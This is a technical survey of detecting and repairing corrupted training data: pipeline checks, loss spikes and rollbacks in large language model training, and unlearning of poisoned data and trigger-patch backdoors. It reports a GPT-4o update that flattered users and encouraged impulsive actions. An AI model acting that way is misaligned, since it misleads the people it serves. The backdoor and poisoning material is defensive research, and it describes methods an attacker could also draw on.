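A daily summary can look normal even when one group of examples has lost an important feature. *Stress-Testing ML Pipelines with Adversarial Data Corruption* (2025) searches for realistic errors of this kind. In one example, wages are more likely to be missing for people who pay for their own health care. The method tries different links between columns and errors to find those that most reduce accuracy or fairness, and it revealed serious, previously unrecognised weaknesses. If the self-paying group makes up 2% of the examples and loses all its wage data, completeness falls from 0.98 to 0.96,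 still within the rolling limits.

Sadeghian and colleagues check data for missing or frozen values and for changes in a feature's average, variance, or typical step from one value to the next. Their check caught 99.9% of obviously corrupted examples and raised no false alarms on clean data. It caught only 0.5% of the subtly corrupted examples, which they had designed to evade it, and this subtle corruption still raised the error rate by 4.1 percentage points.

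Repairing each batch is an alternative to blocking it. *Batchwise Probabilistic Incremental Data Cleaning* (Oliveira, Traina-Jr. and colleagues, 2020) describes a method that looks for suspect values, such as those that are missing or break a rule, and replaces them with the most probable value given the other columns. To save computation, the method retrains its repair models only when a batch's distribution has changed significantly. It would not repair the sound fault unless some rule marked "muted" as suspect. Shankar and colleagues did not try to clean every error, because their models already performed well despite some bad values.

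### Monitoring the model's predictions

Meta has since described several other checks. Meta (2024) reports that its advertising business tests every new version of a model on held-out data before using it, and that this reduced the corruption of model versions by 74% in two years. The test can miss a fault that is also in the held-out data. Separate systems block abnormal features and stop models from learning from data whose labels have shifted abnormally, but Meta gives no false-alarm rates for them and does not mention GATE. Engineers can trace a fault to its cause with HawkEye, a toolkit that Meta (2023) introduced for monitoring and debugging models.

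Instagram also has an alarm based on predictions. Meta's *Journey to 1000 models* (2025) explains that quality problems had gone unnoticed as the number of models grew past 1,000. The alarm uses two measures:

calibration = predicted click rate / actual click rate

normalised entropy = model's loss / loss from always predicting the average click rate

A calibration of 1 is ideal, and a normalised entropy of 1 means the model does no better than a constant guess. A model counts as unstable if either measure leaves its healthy range for any of the model's predictions. Teams have used the alarm to find previously hidden problems.

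In the video example, calibration is 0.36 when the fault begins, 1.00 after retraining and 1.34 after the repair. A calibration alarm would therefore stop while the damaged model was in use and go off again only once the features were correct. Normalised entropy would rise from 0.96 before the fault to 1.00 after retraining, because the model can no longer distinguish muted views from others. In a model with 20,000 features, losing one might barely change normalised entropy.

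Monitoring accuracy alone is not enough, because deliberate poisoning can also leave accuracy almost unchanged until a single batch makes it fall sharply, as Zhu, Guo and colleagues (2023) explain in *Exploring Model Dynamics for Accumulative Poisoning Discovery*.

Faster updates leave less time for these checks. Meta's *Model Freshness Systems at Scale* (2025) reports that new weights took three to six hours to reach users in 2021 and 2022, but about a minute from 2024 on. Teams can choose among three levels of checking. The slowest tests a new version for tens of minutes and then runs it on a tenth of the servers for another 15 minutes. A lighter one takes a few minutes. The fastest makes only basic checks before sending out the update, and relies on detecting failures quickly and returning to an earlier version.

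GATE summarizes data daily, so it cannot stop an update that goes out within a minute. Meta justifies the fastest option by assuming that failures are rare and that fresh updates help more than failures hurt. That may hold for faults that lower performance immediately. But the damage from a fault like the one in the video example may become obvious only after the repair, when many saved versions of the model already contain it.

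## Going back to a saved copy after a failed update

Meta's fastest updates depend on returning quickly to an earlier version when something goes wrong. Developers of large language models also go back to saved copies, sometimes dozens of times in one training run. *K2-Horizon* (2026) gives an unusually full record of this. In it, the K2 Team at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence describes six language models and releases their data and training logs. The largest has 375 billion parameters and uses about 23 billion of them for each token.

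### Checkpoints and the spike detector

The largest model trained on 15.1 trillion tokens in 450,000 steps, with a batch of 33.6 million tokens per step. The training software saved a checkpoint about every 250 steps. Each checkpoint has to hold the weights and two running averages that the optimizer keeps for each weight, which take up about 4.5 terabytes in total at 32-bit precision. All 1,800 checkpoints would have filled 8 petabytes, so the team deleted older ones, usually keeping one from every 5,000 steps.

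A separate program checked for loss spikes, sudden jumps in training error. Every 30 minutes it read the losses from the previous 35 minutes. If ten steps in a row had losses above 0.97 and at least one was above 1.2, it restarted the run from the last checkpoint before the spike. The normal loss was 0.88 late in the first phase of training but about 1 in the second phase, which used a different mix of data, so the 0.97 limit would not have worked there without adjustment.

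To count spikes afterwards, the team compared each loss with recent ones:

z = (loss − median of recent losses) / (1.4826 × median distance of recent losses from their median)

"Recent" means the preceding 1% of the run. The factor 1.4826 makes the median distance comparable to a standard deviation when values follow a bell curve. The formula resembles the rolling limits for Meta's features, but a few extreme values hardly move a median, so one spike does not prevent the next from being detected. A spike begins when z exceeds 5 and ends when z has stayed below 2 for three steps. In one mild case, the loss rose for a single step from 0.89 to 1.07, a z of about 15, so the usual fluctuation was only about 0.012.

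### Forty rollbacks

The team distinguishes a restart, which goes back to the latest checkpoint and repeats at most 250 steps, from a rollback, which goes back to an earlier one. The largest model needed 40 rollbacks, 35 of them after a spike. Each restart or rollback leaves a discarded branch, the steps that the run had taken since that checkpoint and now has to repeat.

| Model | Steps | Spikes in the final run | Spikes on discarded branches | Rollbacks | Deepest rollback, in steps |
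|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 billion parameters | 600,000 | 65 | 2 | 3 | 6,005 |
| 3.7 billion | 1,100,000 | 225 | 1 | 1 | 453 |
| 7 billion | 1,100,000 | 403 | 106 | 43 | 22,124 |
| 32 billion | 1,100,000 | 100 | 5 | 13 | 2,747 |
| 36 billion | 1,100,000 | 30 | 3 | 5 | 2,072 |
| 375 billion, phase 1 | 210,000 | 83 | 184 | 29 | 4,217 |
| 375 billion, phase 2 | 240,000 | 71 | 38 | 11 | 3,761 |

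For the largest model, 69% of the spikes in phase 1 and 35% of those in phase 2 occurred on discarded branches, so they never affected the final weights. These percentages count every repeated attempt separately, so one trouble spot can contribute dozens of spikes.

The deepest of the 40 rollbacks discarded 141 billion tokens of training, just under 1% of the whole run. All 40 together discarded at least 10,000 steps, or 2% of the run. The upper limit is 164,000 steps, or 36%, but that assumes every rollback was as deep as the deepest in its phase, which is very unlikely. Ordinary restarts added to the lost work. According to Kumar, Owen and colleagues (2025) in *ZClip*, loss spikes added 30 days to the training of an earlier 65-billion-parameter model in the same family. Those days used 129 megawatt-hours of electricity.

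The team suspects that spikes continued throughout training because the learning rate was constant. In the smallest model, whose learning rate fell throughout training, 91% of the spikes came in the first 40% of the run. In the other runs, which stayed at their peak learning rate, the share was 43% to 67%. The smallest model also differs in size and training data, so this comparison cannot isolate the effect of the learning rate.

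A later stage of training for the largest model, mostly at lower learning rates, lasted 57,000 steps and needed three rollbacks, the longest of which went back 1,249 steps. The K2 Team calls this stage more stable. Its spikes were smaller and its rollbacks shorter, but it had 5.3 rollbacks per 100,000 steps, compared with 4.6 in phase 2. With only three rollbacks, that difference could easily be due to chance.

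### The trouble near step 199,555

Most spikes in the largest model were brief, and half of those in the final run of phase 1 lasted four steps or fewer, but others did not pass on their own. At step 84,114, for example, the loss began to climb from 0.9 to 5.4, and it was still above normal more than 400 steps later. Training resumed from the copy saved at step 82,001, and the second attempt passed step 84,114 without a spike.

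A more difficult case began around step 199,555, when the loss rose from its normal 0.9 to roughly 18. Engineers restarted the run from step 199,500, but this time one restart was not enough. Of ten attempts from that checkpoint, six reached step 199,538, and in five of those the loss spiked again within a few steps. Engineers then went back to step 196,000. The new attempt got past the point where the loss had spiked, and so did four later attempts from step 199,500.

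More spikes followed near steps 199,860, 199,900 and 200,520. The run restarted from step 200,500 more than forty times, but it got past the last spike only after a rollback to step 200,000.

The program repeated about 20 steps in each of forty attempts, or 800 steps in total, while going back to step 200,000 the first time would have meant repeating about 520. Going back one checkpoint further after each failure would have reached step 200,000 on the third attempt. The K2 Team chose not to limit repeated restarts automatically, because repeated failures at one step alert an engineer, who can then decide how far to go back. That makes sense if an engineer responds quickly, but here the program had made dozens of attempts before the deeper rollback.

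### The batch or the model's state

The failed attempts from step 199,500 cannot show whether the data or the model was at fault, because each started from the same saved state and presumably used the same batches. The rollback to step 196,000 helps to separate the two, provided the data came in the same order again. This time, training reached step 199,500 with somewhat different weights, and all five attempts from there passed the trouble spot. If each had still had a five-in-six chance of failing, all five would have passed only about once in 7,800 times, so the model's state must have mattered.

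The batches probably mattered too. The repeated spikes from the old checkpoint all began within five steps of one another, which suggests that something in those batches triggered them when the model was in that state.

Google had a similar experience in 2022 with PaLM, a model with 540 billion parameters. Kumar and colleagues report that its developers saw more than 20 spikes, and each time went back to an earlier checkpoint and skipped several hundred batches. When they later trained on the same batches from a different checkpoint, the spikes did not return. The developers concluded that a spike requires a rare combination of particular data and a particular optimizer state.

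The smaller K2-Horizon models are further evidence that bad batches were not the main cause of the spikes, because models trained on the same batches had very different numbers of them. The 7-billion and 32-billion-parameter models trained on identical batches at every step, but the first had 403 spikes in its final run and the second had 100. The 3.7-billion and 36-billion-parameter models also shared their batches, and they had 225 and 30. Comparing the steps at which the paired models spiked would be a stricter test, and the public training logs should make it possible.

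### How an optimizer can cause a spike by itself

All six models used a version of Adam. Leaving out minor corrections, its rule for each weight is:

change in a weight = learning rate × average gradient / √(average squared gradient)

Both are running averages, so they reflect recent steps more than old ones. When training goes well, gradients shrink and the divisor shrinks with them. A gradient of a given size then moves the weight further than it would have earlier.

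Bai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Preconditioners Trigger Loss Spikes in Adam*, showed what can follow, using a problem with one weight and no data at all. The loss was half the square of the weight, a smooth bowl with its lowest point at zero. Ordinary gradient descent reaches the bottom at any learning rate below 2. With Adam, even at far lower rates, the loss fell steadily for a while and then suddenly jumped. Each jump came when the learning rate divided by the root of the average squared gradient reached about 38. This matches the limit that they derived:

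limit = (2 / curvature) × (1 + β) / (1 − β)

Here β is the share of the average gradient that carries over from one step to the next. With β at 0.9 and a curvature of 1, the limit is 2 × 1.9 / 0.1, or 38. Past this limit, each step overshoots the minimum by more than the one before.

Larger gradients should make the divisor grow again and shrink the steps, but the divisor responds late. If the average squared gradient keeps 99.9% of its old value at each step, a common setting, and the gradient suddenly becomes ten times larger, the divisor grows by only 5%. Ignoring the averaging of the gradient itself, the next change in the weight is then about 9.5 times its usual size. If the average keeps 95%, as in K2-Horizon, the change is 4.1 times its usual size. Bai and colleagues found that keeping less of the old average effectively reduced spikes. However, the largest K2-Horizon model already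 kept only 95% and still had many spikes, so this setting alone does not prevent them.

The mechanism may explain why close checkpoints kept failing. A checkpoint also restores the optimizer's averages, so going back about 40 steps restores nearly the same dangerous state. Large training runs are rarely exactly repeatable, because tiny rounding differences build up over many steps. An attempt from step 196,000 had more than 3,500 steps to drift onto a slightly different path, while one from step 199,500 had only 38. The K2 Team did not test this explanation, but one of the six attempts from the old checkpoint passed, so the attempts were not identical.

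### Skipping batches

PaLM's developers left the skipped batches out of its final training run. *Every FLOP Counts* (2025) describes how the Ling Team at the Chinese company Ant Group kept such data when training Ling-Plus, a model with 290 billion parameters. When a wide spike (one lasting more than a few steps) begins, the training software cancels the update, saves the batch and retries the step. It also mixes the saved examples into later batches at random. If the spike returns, the software lowers the learning rate for that step.

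The Ling Team found that narrow spikes did little harm, but wide ones sometimes reduced test scores to near-random levels. The team saw no more wide spikes after introducing the method, but it introduced several other stabilizing measures at the same time, so the result does not show how much skipping contributed. The model did eventually train on the skipped examples, and if they alone had caused the spikes, the spikes should have come back.

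Chen, Somasundaram and colleagues tested skipping more directly in *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* (October 2026). They raised the learning rate to provoke spikes in small language models. They then skipped every batch whose loss was more than seven standard deviations from the average of the last 1,000 steps, and restored the optimizer to its state one or two steps earlier. This only delayed the spikes. Leaving out individual tokens with extreme losses, as few as 0.2% of the total, removed the major spikes, but the model learned less well.

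They also looked at the prediction with the highest loss during one spike. The model had to complete the word "Commandery" in an ordinary sentence about a war commemoration. It gave an enormous score to the ending "ible" and had a loss of 610. When the researchers replaced the token before the ending with a comma, the loss fell to 12.7. The model had not trained on this sentence. The extreme loss was a sign of the model's unstable state, which deleting training examples would not have repaired.

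Changing the model worked better than skipping data. Chen and colleagues added adjustable scale factors to the layers that normalize the network's signals and repeated five runs with the same random seeds. The original runs all had spikes, and the altered runs all trained smoothly. The researchers acknowledge that spikes in larger models at ordinary learning rates may behave differently, but what happened with PaLM and in the K2-Horizon episode suggests that the model's state matters in those models too.

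### Clipping with a moving limit

The largest K2-Horizon model had its spikes even though the team clipped its gradients at a size of 1. This limit took effect on only 1.5% of the steps in phase 1 and 0.5% in phase 2. A fixed limit can be too loose late in training, when gradients are normally small. Kumar and colleagues give the example of a gradient of size 0.9 when the average is 0.2, which is far out of the ordinary but still below a limit of 1.

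Their method, ZClip, keeps a running average and standard deviation of the gradient's size. If a gradient is more than 2.5 standard deviations above the average, ZClip shortens it:

new size = average + (2.5² / z) × standard deviation

where z is the number of standard deviations by which the gradient exceeded the average. In the example, suppose the standard deviation is 0.05. Then z is 14, and the gradient shrinks from 0.9 to 0.22. The more extreme a gradient is, the closer ZClip brings it to the average.

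Kumar and colleagues trained models of 1 billion parameters on 50 billion tokens at a learning rate of 0.001. The table also includes AutoClip, an older method that sets its limit from the sizes of all past gradients. HellaSwag tests whether a model can choose a sensible continuation of a short text.

| Clipping method | Loss spikes | Test loss | HellaSwag accuracy, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 2.90 | 31.0 |
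| Fixed limit of 1 | 6 | 2.33 | 43.0 |
| AutoClip | 0 | 2.20 | 48.1 |
| ZClip | 0 | 2.18 | 49.3 |

At a learning rate of 0.0005, the best rate for the fixed limit, ZClip raised HellaSwag accuracy only from 45.3% to 45.6%. Its main benefit was faster training. At 0.003, training failed with the fixed limit, while ZClip matched the fixed limit's best result with 18.6 billion fewer tokens. At 0.005, training failed with both methods.

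Kumar and colleagues had not yet tried ZClip on larger models, but the K2 Team's analysis gives some reason to think a moving limit could help there. In both phases, the odds of a spike nearly doubled after an unusually large gradient in the previous ten steps, while gradients from earlier steps did not help predict it. Ten steps is too little time for an engineer to act, but clipping takes effect within the same step. Even clipping may be too late, since the team notes that the rise in the gradient may already be part of the spike.

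### Spikes and bad data

A loss spike is therefore poor evidence that a batch was corrupt. The Ling Team also traces some spikes to faulty chips. A spike is a reason to inspect the batch, but deleting the batch without inspecting it may only remove good data.

A smooth loss curve is equally poor evidence that the data was sound. Suppose that 0.1% of a K2-Horizon batch, about 34,000 tokens, is gibberish with a loss of 10 instead of 0.9. The batch's average loss rises by 0.009, less than its usual fluctuation. Plausible errors raise the loss even less. The K2 Team trained on roughly 10 trillion tokens of synthetic text and left most of it unverified. The team reasoned that a worked solution with a wrong answer still contains thousands of correct tokens, so the few wrong ones are ordinary label noise.

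A model can also get much worse without a loss spike. At one checkpoint, the 3.7-billion-parameter model's score fell by about 28 points on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, and by about 15 points on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, while the training loss showed nothing unusual. Both scores had recovered by the next checkpoint tested. The Ling Team reports that abnormal test scores during training are typically due to problems in the data the model has just seen, and uses these scores to find the faulty data. Test scores may be a better guide to bad data than loss spikes, but engineers should repeat the test at the next checkpoint before they roll back.

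### The withdrawal of a GPT-4o update

For a model already in public use, the main signs of trouble may be in how it answers people. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT. OpenAI acknowledges in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the update made the model noticeably more sycophantic, meaning too eager to please. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

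The update failed because of how OpenAI trained the model, not because of a computer fault. OpenAI trains its models partly on users' reactions, including the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) adds that immediate thumbs-up signals had too much influence on reinforcement learning, the part of training that rewards a model for well-rated answers.

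A check for faulty data would have found nothing wrong, because a thumbs-up accurately records what a user clicked. But thumbs-ups can be a biased measure of answer quality, because people also like answers that flatter them. This kind of consistent error did the most harm in the spam filter too.

OpenAI said its tests before release had mostly looked good, as had a trial with a small number of users. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy. The trial had the same weakness as Meta's held-out data. If users like flattery, their reactions in a trial will favour a model that their earlier reactions helped to make too flattering.

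OpenAI began to restore an earlier version on 28 April, three days after the release. According to The Decoder, free users had it back by 29 April, and paying users were due to get it later that day. Another update that gave short-term feedback the same weight could have gone wrong in the same way, so OpenAI also planned to change its training methods and the standing instructions it gives the model. The rollback could not undo the advice people had already received from ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users at the time.

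### How far back the last good copy is

A rollback is useful only if a copy was saved before the cause of the trouble, which may have arisen long before the first visible sign. Chen and colleagues describe "time-bomb spikes", in which a model trains normally for most of a run and then gets steadily worse without recovering. In their models, Adam slowly pushed up the scores that the last layer gives to all next tokens. This would be harmless in exact arithmetic, because only the differences between scores affect the probabilities.

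Computers often store these scores in a 16-bit format that is less precise for large numbers. The values it can represent are 1/32 apart between 4 and 8, but 2 apart between 256 and 512. Two competing tokens with scores of 5 and 4 would have probabilities of 73% and 27%. If both scores grow by 300, to 305 and 304, the computer rounds 305 to 304 and the tokens become equally likely.

In tests on 28-million-parameter models, runs with the lowest-precision last layer failed first, while runs with a 32-bit last layer stayed stable. A checkpoint from shortly before such a failure already contains the inflated scores, so restoring it would only postpone the problem. Chen and colleagues removed the cause by replacing Adam in the last layer with a simpler rule, gradient descent with momentum.

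Late detection also increases the amount of training lost in a rollback. The program that monitored K2-Horizon could detect a large spike within about half an hour, while the checkpoints from every 250 steps were still available. But if a fault began at step 100,100 and engineers noticed it 10,000 steps later, when only the checkpoints from every 5,000 steps remained, they would have to return to step 100,000 and discard 339 billion tokens of training.

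The loss from a rollback also depends on whether the data still exists. The K2 Team could train on the same text again, so it lost only computing time. PaLM's rollbacks lost computing time too, and its final model was never trained on the skipped batches. OpenAI lost any real improvements in the GPT-4o update, at least until it could release them in another version.

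## Removing the effect of bad data from a trained model

Sometimes engineers discover a fault months after a model trained on the bad data, when a rollback would discard too much later training. Unlearning is meant to remove the effect of that data from the trained model with less computation than retraining from scratch. Most unlearning methods began as ways to comply with privacy laws, such as the European Union's, that let people demand that a company erase their data.

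A repair can remove a symptom without fixing the cause. For example, the company could add a rule that keeps all mail from known suppliers out of the spam folder. Their invoices would reach the inbox again, but the filter's weight for "invoice" would still be wrong, so new suppliers' invoices would still go to spam.

### Separate models for separate shards

Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Unlearning*, set a strict standard. After a model unlearns an example, every possible set of weights must be exactly as probable as if the example had never been in the training data. Their method, SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced, aggregated), achieves this by limiting in advance how far an example's influence can spread:

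1. It divides the training data at random into shards, so that each example belongs to only one.
2. It trains a separate model on each shard, and these models exchange no information.
3. It feeds each model its shard in slices, and saves the weights before adding each slice.
4. To classify something new, the models vote.

Removing an example then means retraining only the model that saw it, starting from the weights saved before its slice.

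Suppose there are 20 equal shards and retraining everything costs $5,000. If a bad batch lies inside one shard, replacing that shard's model costs a twentieth of this, or $250. If the batch is spread over all 20 shards, the repair costs the full $5,000. When k bad examples fall into shards at random, the share of the data that needs retraining is on average about

share = 1 − (1 − 1/20)^k

This is 5% for one example, 40% for ten and 95% for 60. A night's mail contains far more than 60 messages, so random sharding would save the company almost nothing.

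The company could instead assign each day's mail to one of the 20 shards, in rotation. Wednesday's mail would then affect only one model, and the other 19 could outvote it until engineers replaced that model. But a real change in the mail would also reach only one model a day, so it would take 11 days to reach a majority of them. A fault that lasted 20 days would affect every shard.

Slicing saves the most retraining when the bad data arrived recently. With 50 slices and the same number of passes at each stage, a bad batch in the last slice requires repeating 4% of a shard's training, while one in the 25th requires repeating 76%. The difference is this large because each stage trains on all the earlier slices as well as its own. Although every stage is a warm start, Bourtoule and colleagues found no loss of accuracy from slicing on two data sets when sliced and unsliced models trained for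 equally long.

Sharding lowers accuracy. With 20 shards of 50 slices each, SISA removed 8 examples from shopping records 4.63 times as fast as full retraining, and 18 examples from the SVHN house numbers 2.45 times as fast. Accuracy fell by less than two percentage points in both cases. On ImageNet, a set of 1.28 million photographs in 1,000 classes, removing 39 examples was only 1.36 times as fast as full retraining. Accuracy there, measured by how often the right class was among the model's five best guesses, fell by 19.45 points. Each of the 20 models learned from only about 64 photographs per class.

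In a test with 10 shards of CIFAR-100, starting every model from the same pretrained network reduced the accuracy loss to about 4 points, this time counting only the best guess. But any fault in the pretraining data would affect every model.

*IDSISA* (2026) groups the examples most likely to need removal into a few shards, and uses the models of unaffected shards to help train replacements for the affected ones. It reports better accuracy than SISA, but unlearning took between 6.7% less and 6.4% more time. For corrupted data, this grouping would require guessing in advance which examples will be bad.

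### Why retraining can fail

SISA removes the examples on a list. Privacy requests provide such a list, but engineers who discover a fault may know only some of the bad examples. Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, therefore distinguish the full corrupted set from the part that the developers have identified:

fraction identified = identified corrupted examples / all corrupted examples

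Corrective unlearning tries to remove the effect of all the corrupted data in a training set when developers have identified only some of it. Retraining from scratch without the identified examples works well if developers have found all the corrupted data. Otherwise, the new model trains on the corrupted examples they missed and can learn the same error again.

Goel and colleagues tested two kinds of corruption. In the first, they added a small white patch to 1% of the training images and labelled them all as one class. A model trained on these images learns to assign any image with the patch to that class, which is called a backdoor. In the second, they swapped half the labels between two similar classes, such as cats and dogs in CIFAR-10.

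Retraining did not remove the model's response to the trigger patch until more than 80% of the poisoned images had been identified. If 1% of the CIFAR-10 training set is poisoned, that is 500 images, and removing 80% of them leaves 100 among the remaining 49,600. The model still learns to associate the patch with the attacker's class, because all 100 images pair the two and no clean image contains the patch.

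With the swapped labels, by contrast, retraining helped more when developers had identified more of them. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images of cats, and 2,500 of them had the label "dog". After developers find and remove 80% of the mislabelled images, 500 remain alongside 2,500 correctly labelled cats, so 17% of the cats are still mislabelled. Retraining after finding only some of the bad data is therefore much safer when the training set also has clean data of the same type that contradicts the error.

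### Repairs with part of the bad data

Goel and colleagues compared retraining with four methods that need less compute. One trains the model further on the data that remains after removing the examples identified as bad. Bad Teacher trains the model to give random answers on the identified examples and its old answers on the rest. Scrub alternates between pushing the model away from its old answers on the identified examples and preserving its answers on the others. Selective synaptic dampening (SSD) involves no further training. It uses Fisher information to find weights that matter much more for the identified examples than for the remaining data, and shrinks them.

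The accuracy column shows the percentage-point change on CIFAR-10 images that the corruption did not affect, after removing the trigger and after removing the confusion.

| Method | Removing the trigger | Removing the confusion | Other accuracy | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | Only with over 80% identified | Better as more is identified | +0.8 / +0.4 | 50 |
| Further training | Poor | Better than Scrub | +1.0 / +0.8 | 11 |
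| Bad Teacher | Poor | Poor | +0.3 / +0.2 | 33 |
| Scrub | Poor, but better than further training | Worse than further training | +0.7 / −3.3 | 17 |
| SSD | Works with 10% identified | No improvement | −8.9 / −1.6 | 2 |

SSD removed the trigger even when only 50 of the 500 poisoned images were known, but it also damaged the rest of the model. It probably failed on the swapped labels because the error was spread over many weights that the model also needed for correct answers. With the trigger, a few weights were up to about 800 times as important for the identified images as for the others, so SSD could find them, but no weight reached a ratio of 200 with the swapped labels.

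On medical images with only two possible labels, Scrub removed a trigger when few of the poisoned images had been identified. With two labels, moving the model away from the wrong one moves it toward the right one. *Potion* (Schoepf and Foster, 2024) later adapted SSD for triggers, reducing SSD's average loss of accuracy from 5.68% to 1.41%.

In all of Goel and colleagues' tests, the identified examples were a random sample of the corrupted ones. If the company learned of the fault from complaints by a few large suppliers, however, its list would contain only their invoices, and a method that works from the list might miss what the filter had learned from other suppliers' invoices. An audit of randomly chosen messages would give a more representative list.

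### Subtracting the corruption

Mozafari, Wani and colleagues (2025), in *Subtract the Corruption*, address the case in which the original training data is gone. Their method, CUTS, needs the damaged model and a small set of new examples with the same kind of corruption. Engineers can make these themselves, for example by putting random labels on fresh photographs. CUTS briefly tunes the model on them, which makes the damage worse, and then moves the weights in the opposite direction:

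corrected weights = current weights − s × (weights after tuning − current weights)

CUTS multiplies the change from tuning by s and subtracts the result from the original weight. Suppose the spam filter's weight for "invoice" should be −1.0 but is +1.2. Tuning on more invoices labeled "spam" raises it by 0.55, to +1.75. With s = 4, CUTS subtracts 2.2 and the weight becomes −1.0. With s = 2 the weight is +0.1, and with s = 6 it is −2.1, which would let some fake invoices through.

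CUTS chooses s without clean labels. For a trigger, it takes the smallest s at which the model still assigns the attacker's class to no more than 1% of triggered examples. For wrong labels, it looks for the s at which the model most often assigns the same class to images with similar features, with a penalty if the model stops using some classes.

The table compares CUTS with ordinary tuning on a small set of correctly labelled images. All figures are percent accuracy, and the last column is for a model trained only on the clean part of the data. CLIP and DINOv3 had been trained on large image collections before they were trained on the corrupted data, while ResNet-18 started from random weights.

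| Model and data | Damaged model | After CUTS | After clean tuning | Trained without bad data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, CIFAR-10, 60% random wrong labels | 51.9 | 91.8 | 94.2 | 98.4 |
| CLIP, CIFAR-100, 40% systematic wrong labels | 60.5 | 82.2 | 82.8 | 89.4 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10, 60% random wrong labels | 38.8 | 52.7 | 57.2 | 85.0 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100, 10% random wrong labels | 61.0 | 60.2 | 60.9 | 68.1 |
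| DINOv3, clothing photographs with real errors | 66.4 | 69.3 | 71.6 | not available |

Across the tests of wrong labels with CLIP, CUTS recovered an average of 69% of the lost accuracy, more than clean tuning did. For networks that started from random weights, it recovered an average of 27%. In the clothing test, which is closest to what a company would face, 1,000 correct labels helped more than 1,000 deliberately wrong ones.

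CUTS was much more useful against triggers. Clean tuning left CLIP's accuracy high, but the trigger still worked almost every time. Mozafari and colleagues calculated a single score by multiplying accuracy by the share of triggered images that resisted the attack. Clean tuning scored 0, CUTS scored 90.3, and models trained without the poison scored 94.5. Potion scored 54.5, but its designers meant it for poisoned examples from the original training set, not newly made ones.

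The method will probably fail if the engineers imitate the wrong kind of corruption, because the change in weights then points in the wrong direction. In the clothing test, the researchers did not know the true pattern of errors and assumed they were random, which may explain the modest gain. CUTS also relies on the corruption and the correct knowledge changing the weights in different directions. Good pretraining seems to separate these directions, which would explain the poor results from random starting weights. If a gang really had begun sending fake invoices in the same months as the labelling fault, the two directions would nearly coincide, and subtracting the corruption would erase much of the correct knowledge. Predictions for rare examples are also at risk. As s increased, the supposedly clean images whose predictions changed first were often unusual, and some turned out to be mislabelled.

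If the company still has the weights from before the bad training, it may not need CUTS. Mozafari and colleagues moved CLIP's weights step by step from their old values to the damaged ones, as is done when merging old and new language models. Accuracy on new images first rose as the model fitted the correctly labelled examples, then fell as it fitted the mislabelled ones. A small trusted test set would be enough to find the best point between the old and damaged weights.

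### Erasing suspected errors after each task

*ErrorEraser* (Cao, Wei and colleagues, 2025) builds unlearning into a model that learns one task after another. It doesn't need a list of errors or the data from earlier tasks. While the network learns a task, a second model estimates how common each example's features are among examples with the same label. After the task, ErrorEraser treats the least typical examples as probable errors. It adds an extra class to the network's output, tunes the network to assign these examples to that class, and then deletes the class, which is supposed to remove the wrong knowledge as well.

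Cao and colleagues tested ErrorEraser on CIFAR-10, split into five tasks of two classes each, with half the labels wrong in some tasks. Adding it to EWC, a method that reduces forgetting by protecting weights that matter for earlier tasks, raised the final average accuracy from 69.5% to 78.3%. The test specified which pair of classes each image belonged to, so guessing would have scored 50%. Self-Purified Replay, which filters a store of past examples, reached 73.9% but took about 20,000 seconds per task, compared with 70 for ErrorEraser and 40 for ordinary training.

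EWC without ErrorEraser reached only 74.9% when all the labels were correct. Removing every effect of the wrong labels should not raise the result above that, so part of the gain probably comes from ErrorEraser's additional training objective. On WebVision, where about 20% of the labels have real errors, ErrorEraser raised the final accuracy of three methods by only 0.3 to 0.6 points.

ErrorEraser depends on errors being unusual. Wednesday's invoices all had the same wrong label, so they would form a large, typical group within "spam", and the method would not erase them. It might instead erase a correctly labelled message of a rare kind.

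### When the list of bad data is complete

Identifying every corrupted example does not guarantee that its effect can be removed from the model. In *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024) gave eight unlearning methods every poisoned example and up to 10% of the computing used in the original training. They tested an 18-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 and GPT-2, a small language model, on film reviews. No method removed the effects of every kind of poison.

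Some poisoned images were meant to lower overall accuracy. With 1,250 of them in the training set, the ResNet scored 69.6%, compared with 89.2% for a network retrained without them. Ten more epochs on the clean data alone raised the score to 86.7%. Scrub reached 84.2%, while retraining only the last layers from random weights gave 43.3%. Gradient ascent, which reverses ordinary training on the poisoned examples, reduced the network's accuracy to chance.

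Further training on clean data was a fairly good remedy for low accuracy. But it typically failed against targeted poison, which makes a model misclassify a few images the attacker chose while overall accuracy remains high.

A common test of unlearning can also miss damage that remains. A membership inference attack tries to tell whether a model trained on a particular example, usually by checking whether its loss on that example is unusually low. Most of the eight methods did well on this test. Pawelczyk and colleagues then looked for a subtler trace. They had added faint random noise to some training images and kept a record of it. After unlearning, they compared the noise in each image with the gradient that shows how changing each pixel would alter the loss:

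trace = sum over pixels of (noise × gradient) / (noise level × size of gradient)

If the model has no trace of the noise, positive and negative products cancel, so their average over many images is close to zero. None of the methods fully restored the ResNet or GPT-2 to the level of a model that had never seen the noise. The loss on an example can therefore look normal while the example still influences the weights.

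Pawelczyk and colleagues suggest that poisoned examples move a model in directions that clean examples do not affect, a pattern they found in a linear regression. In a simple classifier trained on fixed image features, they also found that poisoned examples moved the weights much further than the same number of ordinary examples did. A short repair may therefore end too soon, and one that uses only clean data may never correct the damaged weights.

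*MUBox* (2025), another independent comparison, also gave the methods a full list of the poisoned images and found that success varied greatly with the attack. For flipped labels, a method that pushes many weights to zero achieved the best balance. Another method, PGU, could no longer preserve the network's accuracy when the number of flipped labels rose from 2,500 to 5,000.

### Unlearning with a stored gradient

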